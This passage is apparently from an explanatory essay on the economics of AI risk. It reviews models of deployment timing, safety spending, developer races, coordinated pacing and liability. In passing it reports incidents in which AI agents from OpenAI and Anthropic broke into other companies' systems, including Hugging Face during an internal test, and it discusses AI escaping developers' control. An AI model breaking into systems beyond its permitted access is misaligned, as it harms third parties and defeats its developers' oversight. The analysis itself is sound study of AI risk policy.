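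They assume that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the optimal rate depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, delaying adoption postpones that discovery as well as the benefits.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference in his two-period model. Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 25% chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected gain in the first period is zero, so only the value of learning matters. If use reveals the harm and people can undo adoption, they should adopt everywhere immediately and stop if AI proves harmful. If use reveals the harm but they can't undo adoption, they should adopt at half scale, which teaches them something and limits how much adoption they can't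 reverse. If they can't undo adoption but laboratory tests can reveal the harm, they should wait for the tests.

Much of the disagreement about delay may therefore come from people thinking about different harms. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. A society can survive and learn from these harms, but not from extinction. OpenAI's break-out tests during its September pause were laboratory learning in Gans's sense, and a pause is useful to the extent that a developer uses it for such work.

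### What delay costs people now alive

If advanced AI would cure most diseases, people who die during a delay lose the chance of a much longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if

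(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97%. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumed medical progress. If people gained only 20 years instead, the cutoff would be 33%.

The more practical question is how long to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the added safety raises a person's chance of surviving the launch by more than the risk of dying that year lowers it. He assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower than 2.5% because most people with 40 years left will not die soon. At the actual rate, a reduction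 of 0.6 points would be enough. A short delay therefore loses about a third as many lives as the basic model implies.

Discounting the later centuries of a very long life also favours waiting, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours haste. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can work on the finished system. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do harm by pushing development to less scrupulous groups or into secret military programmes, or by coming too early and leaving people unwilling to accept a later one.

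No single launch date suits everyone, even if all agree on the risk, because old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people do. The calculation also ignores people who do not yet exist. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that deciding which timeline is best overall would mean considering other important factors too. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. If so, AI company executives could fear for their own lives and still move faster than would be best for humanity.

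### Disputed inputs

Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. According to Bostrom, the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain. At the other end, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an estimate below 1% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even below 1%, the value of safety varies widely, since removing a tenth of the risk is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans if the risk is 0.5% and $34 billion if it is 0.01%.

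Averaging the estimates gives the pessimists a lot of influence. If nine equally credible experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%, the average is about 1.1%, eleven times what most of them believe. An expected-value calculation uses that average, so a sceptic has to show that the pessimist is not credible, rather than just that most experts disagree.

Some economists reject the exercise itself. Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* (2023) that nobody can foresee where such a large technological change will lead, and that elaborate arguments for catastrophe create an illusion of predictability. This is a good reason to distrust a budget stated to a decimal place. Jones himself told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. But companies and governments still have to decide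 how much to spend, and spending nothing also rests on a guess about the danger. They can at least ask how large a risk would have to be to justify the cost of a particular precaution, and then judge whether the actual risk could plausibly be that large.

Large sacrifices for safety are hard to justify if the estimated risk is low. At a risk of 0.1%, Jones's formula gives a safety budget of zero even before its units are corrected, and the gamble in his second model is worth taking at every γ in the table. In Bostrom's setting, if the risk is 1%, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of it to be worthwhile, even at the actual death rate. Justifying a permanent ban or a very long pause therefore requires either a high estimate of the risk or a heavy weight on future generations, together with modest expectations for medicine.

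Inexpensive precautions are much easier to justify. In the earlier invented example, testing that cost $150 million removed four fifths of the chance of a $94 billion accident. That testing is worth its cost to society if the chance of an accident is above about 1 in 500. Precautions against ordinary harms can be justified without estimating the chance of extinction. For example, monitoring that stops AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems is worth buying if it costs less than the break-ins would.

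## How competition leads developers to discount shared risks

A precaution can benefit society overall and still put the company that takes it behind its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose that capability can vary as much as safety can, that no team knows how capable it is, and that each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams then settle on s = 1/2 and five teams on s = 1/5, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If they consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, two teams take every precaution and five run a 60% risk. Although no team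 wants a disaster, each trims its precautions because the others might, until the added danger of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning, a pattern economists call a race to the bottom.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons developers may race: they want the prize, or each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, N equally capable developers go through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business worth B, and one also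 wins a prize worth Π, such as a dominant position in the market.

Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The total hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 1% a month for a year gives a total of 12%, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. V is the fall in total hazard if every developer took one month longer.

Under a common rule that binds all the developers, an extra month lowers the hazard by V. It also postpones everyone's profits, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. Nobody gains on anybody else, so the chances of winning the prize stay the same. The developers as a group should therefore accept the month if

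V ≥ r

When a developer decides alone, its delay reduces the hazard by only V/N, because its own research produces one Nth of the total. That reduction protects all N businesses, but the developer counts only the protection of its own. It still bears the full cost r of postponing its profits.

It also falls behind in the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a high κ means that speed matters a lot. When all the developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize Π, and dividing by the developer's expected value of Π/N + B, gives the loss as a fraction of what the developer has at stake. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The developer accepts the month if

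V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three developers, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The winner's company ends up worth four times as much as each loser's. If one developer waits a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers its expected value by 2.5%. It loses another 0.25% because its profits come later. Its delay removes only a third of V, so V has to reach three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before waiting is worthwhile for that developer. Under a common rule for all three, V only has to reach 0.25%.

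Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that 8.3%, the damage to the other two developers that each developer ignores accounts for 0.5, and the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5. If the chance of surviving the takeoff period were 25%, each developer would turn down a month's delay even if a month taken by all three would raise that chance to nearly 27%.

### How fast the developers race

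Gan calculates what happens when each developer applies its own test, when a lottery awards the prize regardless of speed, and when a common rule sets the same research share for every developer.

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
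| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research but lengthens the takeoff period by only about four years. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of compute. Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Without that progress, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to the hazard, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down.

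The share of the difference in risk that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the other force, developers' failure to count in full the hazard their research adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction under a common rule. If each developer instead counted that hazard in full but still competed for the prize, it would accept a month's delay once V reached 2.75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Removing the contest as well would then provide the remaining 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

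Competition and the discounting of shared risks multiply each other's effects. If a developer counts only a third of the danger, waiting must reduce the hazard three times as much as it would if the developer counted all of it, to make up for what the developer loses by waiting, including its chance at the prize.

Gan repeats the exercise for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

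| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| V at which a racing developer accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, competition is no longer the larger cause on average, but it still makes catastrophe more than six times as likely as it would be under a common rule.

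### Where the numbers come from

These figures are illustrative, not measurements or forecasts. The 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the estimate that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan uses the 40% estimate to derive how effective safety research is. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and set κ to the value that produces that share.

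The model thus estimates the strength of the contest from the racing that other factors leave unexplained. If developers race this hard when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, discounting and shared danger can't fully explain it, so the model attributes the rest to the prize. When the chance is 25%, less is left to explain, and the fitted contest is much weaker. A year's head start then multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main example, although nothing about the market has changed.

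Developers may also race hard because they believe the risk is far below 75%. At a risk below about 12%, discounting and shared danger are enough in the model to push developers past the assumed pace, even without a contest. The medians of 5% and 10% from the surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier fall in that range. Gan replies that those estimates also cover slower paths, so the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

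The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so little time that moving through it faster greatly reduces exposure, and no value of κ makes spending half the compute on research a stable choice. It also fails if safety research achieves too little, or if almost four fifths or more of the danger comes from having a model in use rather than from training a stronger one. Racing can continue even when the calibration fails. With κ kept at 0.075 and a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months, developers put all their compute except the safety share into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% to 79%.

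The common rule is not the social optimum either, because it maximizes the developers' joint profit and leaves out both the people a catastrophe would kill and the customers who would gain from earlier AI. The best timeline for society could be longer or shorter than 69 months. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms deploy too early even when the timing that maximizes their joint profit is also best for society. In the same model, firms can also deploy too late because they wait for rivals to do the risky experimenting.

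### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, both forces disappear if every developer publishes its capability findings at once. All developers then work at the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead. The shared danger also stops distorting their decisions, because a developer that does more research adds to everyone's hazard but brings everyone's profits forward in the same proportion. Each developer therefore faces the same tradeoff as the industry and slows to the pace that a common rule would set.

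Publication would achieve less in practice than in the model. A developer that delays publication keeps its lead during the delay, and one that keeps some research private can still use that research to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model leaves out criminals too, because the only danger it includes is AI escaping its developers' control, but somebody who wants to build a weapon could also copy a published method.

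One developer slowing down alone has far less effect than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because with that developer almost out of the contest, each has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same restriction would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint by one developer also achieves a similarly small share of the collective effect. If one developer limits itself to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three had the same limit.

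How rivals respond when one developer slows down depends on the size of the prize. In the main example, a slight slowdown doesn't change the pace of the other two developers, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

More safety research also has a limited effect on risk, because developers respond to safer technology by going faster. If all three developers put 25% of their compute into safety research, they raise capability research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower that chance to 4%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers controls and audits but does not set a pace for development.

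### Does it help to have fewer developers?

In Gan's model, risk rises as more developers join. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research and run a 53% risk. Four would put in 95%, all the compute that safety research leaves free, and run an 81% risk.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, firms draw on a fixed industry-wide pool of resources, which they divide between reaching AGI quickly and making it safe. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

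They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI is so dangerous that achieving it is worth less than nothing on average, yet the firms still race for it. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical level and more dangerous when it is above. A government that restricts access to chips could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many companies are in the race.

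Racing for a prize with a negative value sounds irrational, but Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would reach a firm whether or not it took part. It might as well compete and hope to win. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company, that a catastrophe would cost it 40, and that whoever builds AGI runs a 30% risk of catastrophe. If two companies race, each has an even chance of winning. These are the company's expected results:

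| | Rival stays out | Rival builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 0 | −12 |
| Company builds AGI | −5 | −8.5 |

Building AGI has a negative value in both columns. But if the rival is building it, the company loses less by joining (8.5) than by staying out (12). If the rival stays out, the company should stay out too. In some models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals can keep each other to a slower pace.

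One of the three co-authors had reached the opposite conclusion about extra rivals a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In the paper's model, each company chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Survival depends only on the loosest restrictions any company chooses, so a company that is stricter than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the companies therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the company keenest to win determines how strict they can be.

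A lone developer takes no risk in this model, because it wins anyway. The risk is highest with two companies. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and an AI that is 1% stronger has 3% better odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two companies, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If strength matters ten times as much, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. The risk falls because a company with more rivals is less likely to beat them all by slightly loosening its restrictions, while its own death, as Polborn points out, would be just as bad.

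The model has other stable outcomes, but these are the best. If every company is already as reckless as possible, one company's caution changes nothing, so they may all stay that way.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models assume a developer stands to lose. Let v be the value of the prize divided by everything else that a catastrophe would take from the developer. Gan also considers a version in which each developer's research carries a fixed hazard however many developers there are. In that version, the contest pulls developers towards speed by an amount proportional to

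(N − 1)v / [N(N + v)]

and the same expression appears in Polborn's condition for looser restrictions. These are its values:

| v | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The pressure to discount shared risks is strongest when the number of rivals, N, is about 1 + √(1 + v), where v is the value of winning relative to everything else a developer has at stake. In Polborn's model, players fear for their lives, so v is small and the pressure peaks at two rivals. In Gan's model, developers can lose only their businesses, and the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the business, so the pressure peaks at three. If a company cares about little except winning, v is large, and the pressure is stronger with five rivals than with two.

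The models also differ on whether each new developer adds a danger of its own. In Polborn's model it does not, because restrictions that are safe for one company's AI are safe for everyone's. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard per developer, total risk is higher with five developers than with one, even where each of them slows down. Polborn's assumption fits a situation where all the companies use similar methods and the open question is whether those methods work on very capable systems. Gan's fits ordinary security failures, such as the separate incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, because a good record at one company would not have prevented the other's breach.

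The effect of competition also depends on where developers get their compute. In Gan's model, each developer brings its own, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, newcomers take a share of the existing pool. The shared pool is probably the more realistic assumption over a year or two, while chips are scarce, and Gan's is probably more realistic over a decade.

Even in the 2013 model, a smaller field is not always safer. Extra teams raise the risk if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, or if every team knows everyone's. But if each team knows only its own, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, when capability varies five times as much as safety and the teams are half as hostile as they could be, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Justifying a policy of merging AI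 companies for safety would take better evidence about these assumptions than anyone has.

### If the developers would die too

An AI that killed everyone would kill its developers and destroy their companies. Some people conclude that the worst risks are not externalities, and that a rational, well-informed developer has no reason to race. On this view, the problem is that nobody can foresee AI's effects, and the remedy is more research rather than a tax.

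A developer has a stake in reducing extinction risk, but it is a tiny part of the total. At the value of life used earlier, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to each person. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and its shares are worth $1 trillion. Removing that point is worth $500 million to the employees and $10 billion to the shareholders. It is worth $34 trillion to Americans as a whole, more than 3,000 times the combined value to employees and shareholders. Even if the company took full account of its own destruction, it would not spend $11 billion to remove that risk.

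A developer gets a much larger share of the profits than of any deaths. If the two shares were equal, however tiny, its choice would suit everyone else, for the same reason that full publication works in Gan's model. As it is, even an executive who values his own life at 100 times the usual figure would accept another percentage point of risk for $10 million, and winning the race might add $1 billion to his fortune.

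Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even a developer's own stake in avoiding catastrophe no longer affects its decision to join. In the invented example with two companies, a company whose rival is building AGI faces an expected loss of 12 from catastrophe whether it joins or not. Joining is better by 3.5, the expected value of its chance at the prize. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 4,000 instead of 40, the company would expect −1,196.5 from joining and −1,200 from staying out, so joining would still be better by 3.5. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Two developers who each count their own ruin in full also deploy too early, because together they lose twice what either one counts, and even that total leaves out the losses of everyone outside the race.

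The cancellation is exact only if the company's decision has no effect on the risk. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 30.1%, with a loss of 4,000 at stake, the company would do better to stay out. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore restrain a developer that thinks its own conduct affects the risk. In Gan's model, for example, developers with no prize to compete for put 5.2% of their compute into research when the full-speed risk is 25%, and only 0.33% when it is 75%. The objection is right that self-preservation has some effect, but when Gan's three developers have a prize to win, they run the 75% risk despite it.

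The objection is also right that ignorance is a separate problem. A developer that underestimates the danger may kill itself along with everyone else, and better evidence could change its mind without any tax. Whether it starts building depends on its own estimate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works through a game in which two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. Building it while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if

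q < W / (W + D)

where q is the builder's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is how bad the catastrophe would be. If D is nine times W, the cutoff is 10%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have both given estimates of 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero". Commenters on the essay point out that the hope of a much longer life could make W larger for an executive. If he thought winning as good as a catastrophe was bad, he would build at any risk below 50%.

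When several companies could build AGI, one low estimate of the risk is enough to start a race. If each company has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the risk is below its cutoff, and five companies judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67%. Real companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap and the increase would be smaller. But people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to found AI companies, so the people who run them probably lean towards optimism. Once the most optimistic company has started, the others are in the right-hand column of the earlier table, where a company that expects AGI to do more harm than good can still gain by joining.

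## When competing developers slow down without being told to

In the earlier example, each of the two companies gained by joining the race because it took its rival's decision as fixed. But real companies watch each other for years and can change course. If one slows down and the other follows, the danger falls for both, so even a company that cares only about profit may slow down without a rule requiring it.

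### Two firms and a safe speed

The strongest theoretical case that competing developers can slow down without being told to comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of capability that people can handle safely also rises, at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Disaster is impossible while both firms stay at or below that level. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time, and exceeding it by more may raise the risk but never lowers it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

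"Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does. Racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Suppose g is 0.5, α is 10% a year and β is 6%.

| | Yearly growth of a firm's profit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% − 6% = 4% | Yes |
| Both pace | 5% − 3% = 2% | None |
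| The firm paces, its rival races | 5% − 6% = −1% | None until the rival passes the safe level |

Suppose the firms are tied at the safe level. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]. If both race, profits grow at α − β but may end at any time. A constant hazard h works like extra discounting, so each dollar is worth 1/[r + h − (α − β)]. Pacing pays at least as well as racing if

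r − g(α − β) ≤ r + h − (α − β)

which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. In the example, α − β is 0.04, so the hazard must be at least 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. At a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, pacing is worth 33 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 25. If the hazard rises during the race, h stands for the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would be worth the same.

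### How much danger it takes

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together, but each firm controls only its own speed. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm can gain by departing alone. The paper finds two cutoffs for the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% | Racing only |
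| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs. Below it, a firm can always race and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, because its profit only rises when its rival slows down. An agreement to pace would therefore collapse. Above the cutoff, the firms can sustain the agreement if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops.

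The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress sets the leader back 6% a year whether or not the leader slows. If the leader alone slows to the safe speed, it gives up five percentage points of growth, compared with two if both firms slowed. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 5%, and even then the safety lasts only until the rival catches up.

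Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down alone ends up with 1.5% less than it would have by racing. In this range, the firms need a good reason to expect restraint from each other. The size of the disaster matters here because one firm's restraint now affects what its rival does next, whereas it cancelled out in the race that Tan described.

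Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 1% and 2.5%. Pacing firms also develop AI faster, because the safe speed is higher.

Pacing is harder to start once capability is far ahead of safety. Firms would have to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up, while their existing systems remained dangerous. In the example, with a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, tied firms would keep racing if the wait were longer than about six years.

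A hazard that is "low" for the firms may be very high for everyone else. In the example, the firms race at a hazard of 1.9% a year, which amounts to a 17% chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has been able to see the other's exact progress. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the paper adds a lag during which a new model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close, so the threat of retaliation deters it less.

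With the growth rates from the example, a discount rate of 5% and a constant hazard, these are the longest lags at which pacing can last:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.1 years |
| 2.5% a year | 5.6 years |
| 3% a year | 11.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any length |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If all the rates were monthly, as they might be in a much faster industry, the lags would be in months rather than years.

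In this version, racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every hazard, even above the upper cutoff. This is partly because the paper uses a less demanding definition of equilibrium here, and partly because when two firms are level and one will race regardless, the other cannot make the world safer by slowing down.

The paper's remedy is to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. It mentions METR, which tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator. The evaluator would help only if rivals learned what it saw.

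Faster news about a rival can also make cooperation harder, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, showed in a related model. There, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. In one of their examples the danger is extreme, so even a small chance that the rival is rational can justify stopping. Suppose each firm puts that chance at about 8%. Their formulas then give different results depending on how long it takes, on average, for a firm to learn that the other has stopped:

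- At three units of time, both firms can stop on the same date, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- At one and a half units, each firm would rather keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- At half a unit, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

Moderately fast monitoring is therefore worse than slow monitoring in this example, because it leaves developers little to lose by waiting for proof but doesn't make it safe to go first.

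### Releasing too early or too late

Developers also compete over when to release a finished model. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. Either product may be unsafe. Releasing a product early reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

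Some invented numbers show how competition can distort the decision in either direction. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period for the whole market, while an unsafe one costs $200 million in liability, and firms that release together split these sums. The chance that a product is unsafe is 40%. The products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. In the first case, private testing finds every unsafe product and the first mover keeps 90% of the market. In the second, testing finds 80% of unsafe products and the first mover keeps only 55%. These are a firm's expected profits:

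| $ million | Large head start, perfect test | Small head start, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 30 | 15.6 |
| Both release now | 20 | 20 |
| The firm releases, its rival waits | 34 | 13 |
| The firm waits, its rival releases | 6 | 27 |

In the first case, the firms would each earn $30 million if both waited. But each firm earns more by releasing, whether its rival waits ($34 million instead of $30 million) or releases ($20 million instead of $6 million), so both release and earn $20 million. They learn nothing from the early release that the test would not have shown. This is a race to the bottom over timing, and a larger head start makes it more likely.

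Similar technology also makes early release more likely. If one product is safe, a similar rival product is probably safe too, so the firm expects competition and wants a head start. If the two risks were independent, the rival's product might fail and leave the firm with the whole market even without a head start. In the first case, independent risks would make waiting the better choice as long as the rival also waited. But if each firm expected the other to release, both would still release, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out.

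In the second case, the firms would earn more if both released now. But each does better by waiting, because it could learn for free from its rival's release whether its own product is safe, so both wait and earn $15.6 million instead of $20 million. This free-riding can lead to fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' joint profit, but the delay may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

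For a given head start, firms tend to release too early when the risk is moderate and too late when it is higher. When the risk is high enough, no firm wants to release early, with or without competition. This threshold is a 73% chance that a product is unsafe, assuming liability equals the profit from a safe product and both periods count equally.

### Why full liability can deter too much

Even without a rival, a developer may choose a different release date from the one that is best for society, because it ignores both uncompensated harm and its customers' surplus. Choi and colleagues show that the two errors cancel out if

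uncompensated harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose an unsafe product causes $100 million of harm, of which the developer must pay $20 million. A safe product gives customers a surplus of $80 million and the developer a profit of $20 million. For both harm and benefit, the ratio of other people's share to the developer's is 80/20, or 4. The developer's expected gain or loss is therefore a fifth of society's. If the only choice is whether to release the product once, both the developer and society can expect to gain from releasing it when the chance of harm is below 50%.

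If the developer had to pay the full $100 million, it would release the product only if the chance of harm were below 1 in 6, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only a fifth of the benefits. At a 30% chance of harm, the release would be worth $40 million to society, but the developer would expect to lose $16 million and would cancel it.

However, the liability level that leads a developer to make the right release decision can lead it to spend the wrong amount on safety. Suppose that $3 million of extra work would cut the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. This would be worth $10 million to society but only $2 million to a developer with $20 million of liability, so the developer would not do the work. With full liability, the work would be worth $6 million to the developer, so it would do it. Choi and colleagues leave this kind of investment out of their model.

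Getting liability right does not stop a race to the bottom between two firms, because each can still gain by releasing first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing head starts and making AI systems less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academic researchers more computing power. If that is not enough, they see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

### How closely real developers fit the theory

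The models of pacing and release timing have only two firms each. The frontier has more. Gan lists five developers that signed the White House Accord, and there are also foreign rivals. Restraint is still possible in theory with more firms, because the main result of *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of them when they can immediately see a rival stop. But it is harder for a developer to trust that every rival will hold back. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to do so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is only 66%. In Gan's model, one company's restraint also achieves far less than a common rule.

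Hidden models are probably more dangerous in reality than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which assumes that a model can't harm anyone until the firm deploys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in an internal test. Even if a developer agreed to pace its public releases, models its rivals had never seen could still be dangerous.

For pacing to work, the firms must also agree about the danger. In the example, pacing requires a hazard of at least 2% a year. If one firm believes the hazard is 3% and the other believes it is 1%, the second will race, and the first cannot secure a safe outcome by slowing down. The firms also need to agree on what the safe level of capability is and how quickly it is rising. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so nobody can say which of the three ranges the industry is in. Fudenberg and Koh note that in January 2026 the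 heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their rivals paused too. Firms in the middle range would have that preference, but it does not show that they would trust each other enough to pause.

The models also assume that safety progress happens by itself. In reality, developers do much of the safety research, and a developer that shares its results also helps its rivals. If each developer leaves the work to the others, g falls and the hazard needed to sustain pacing rises.

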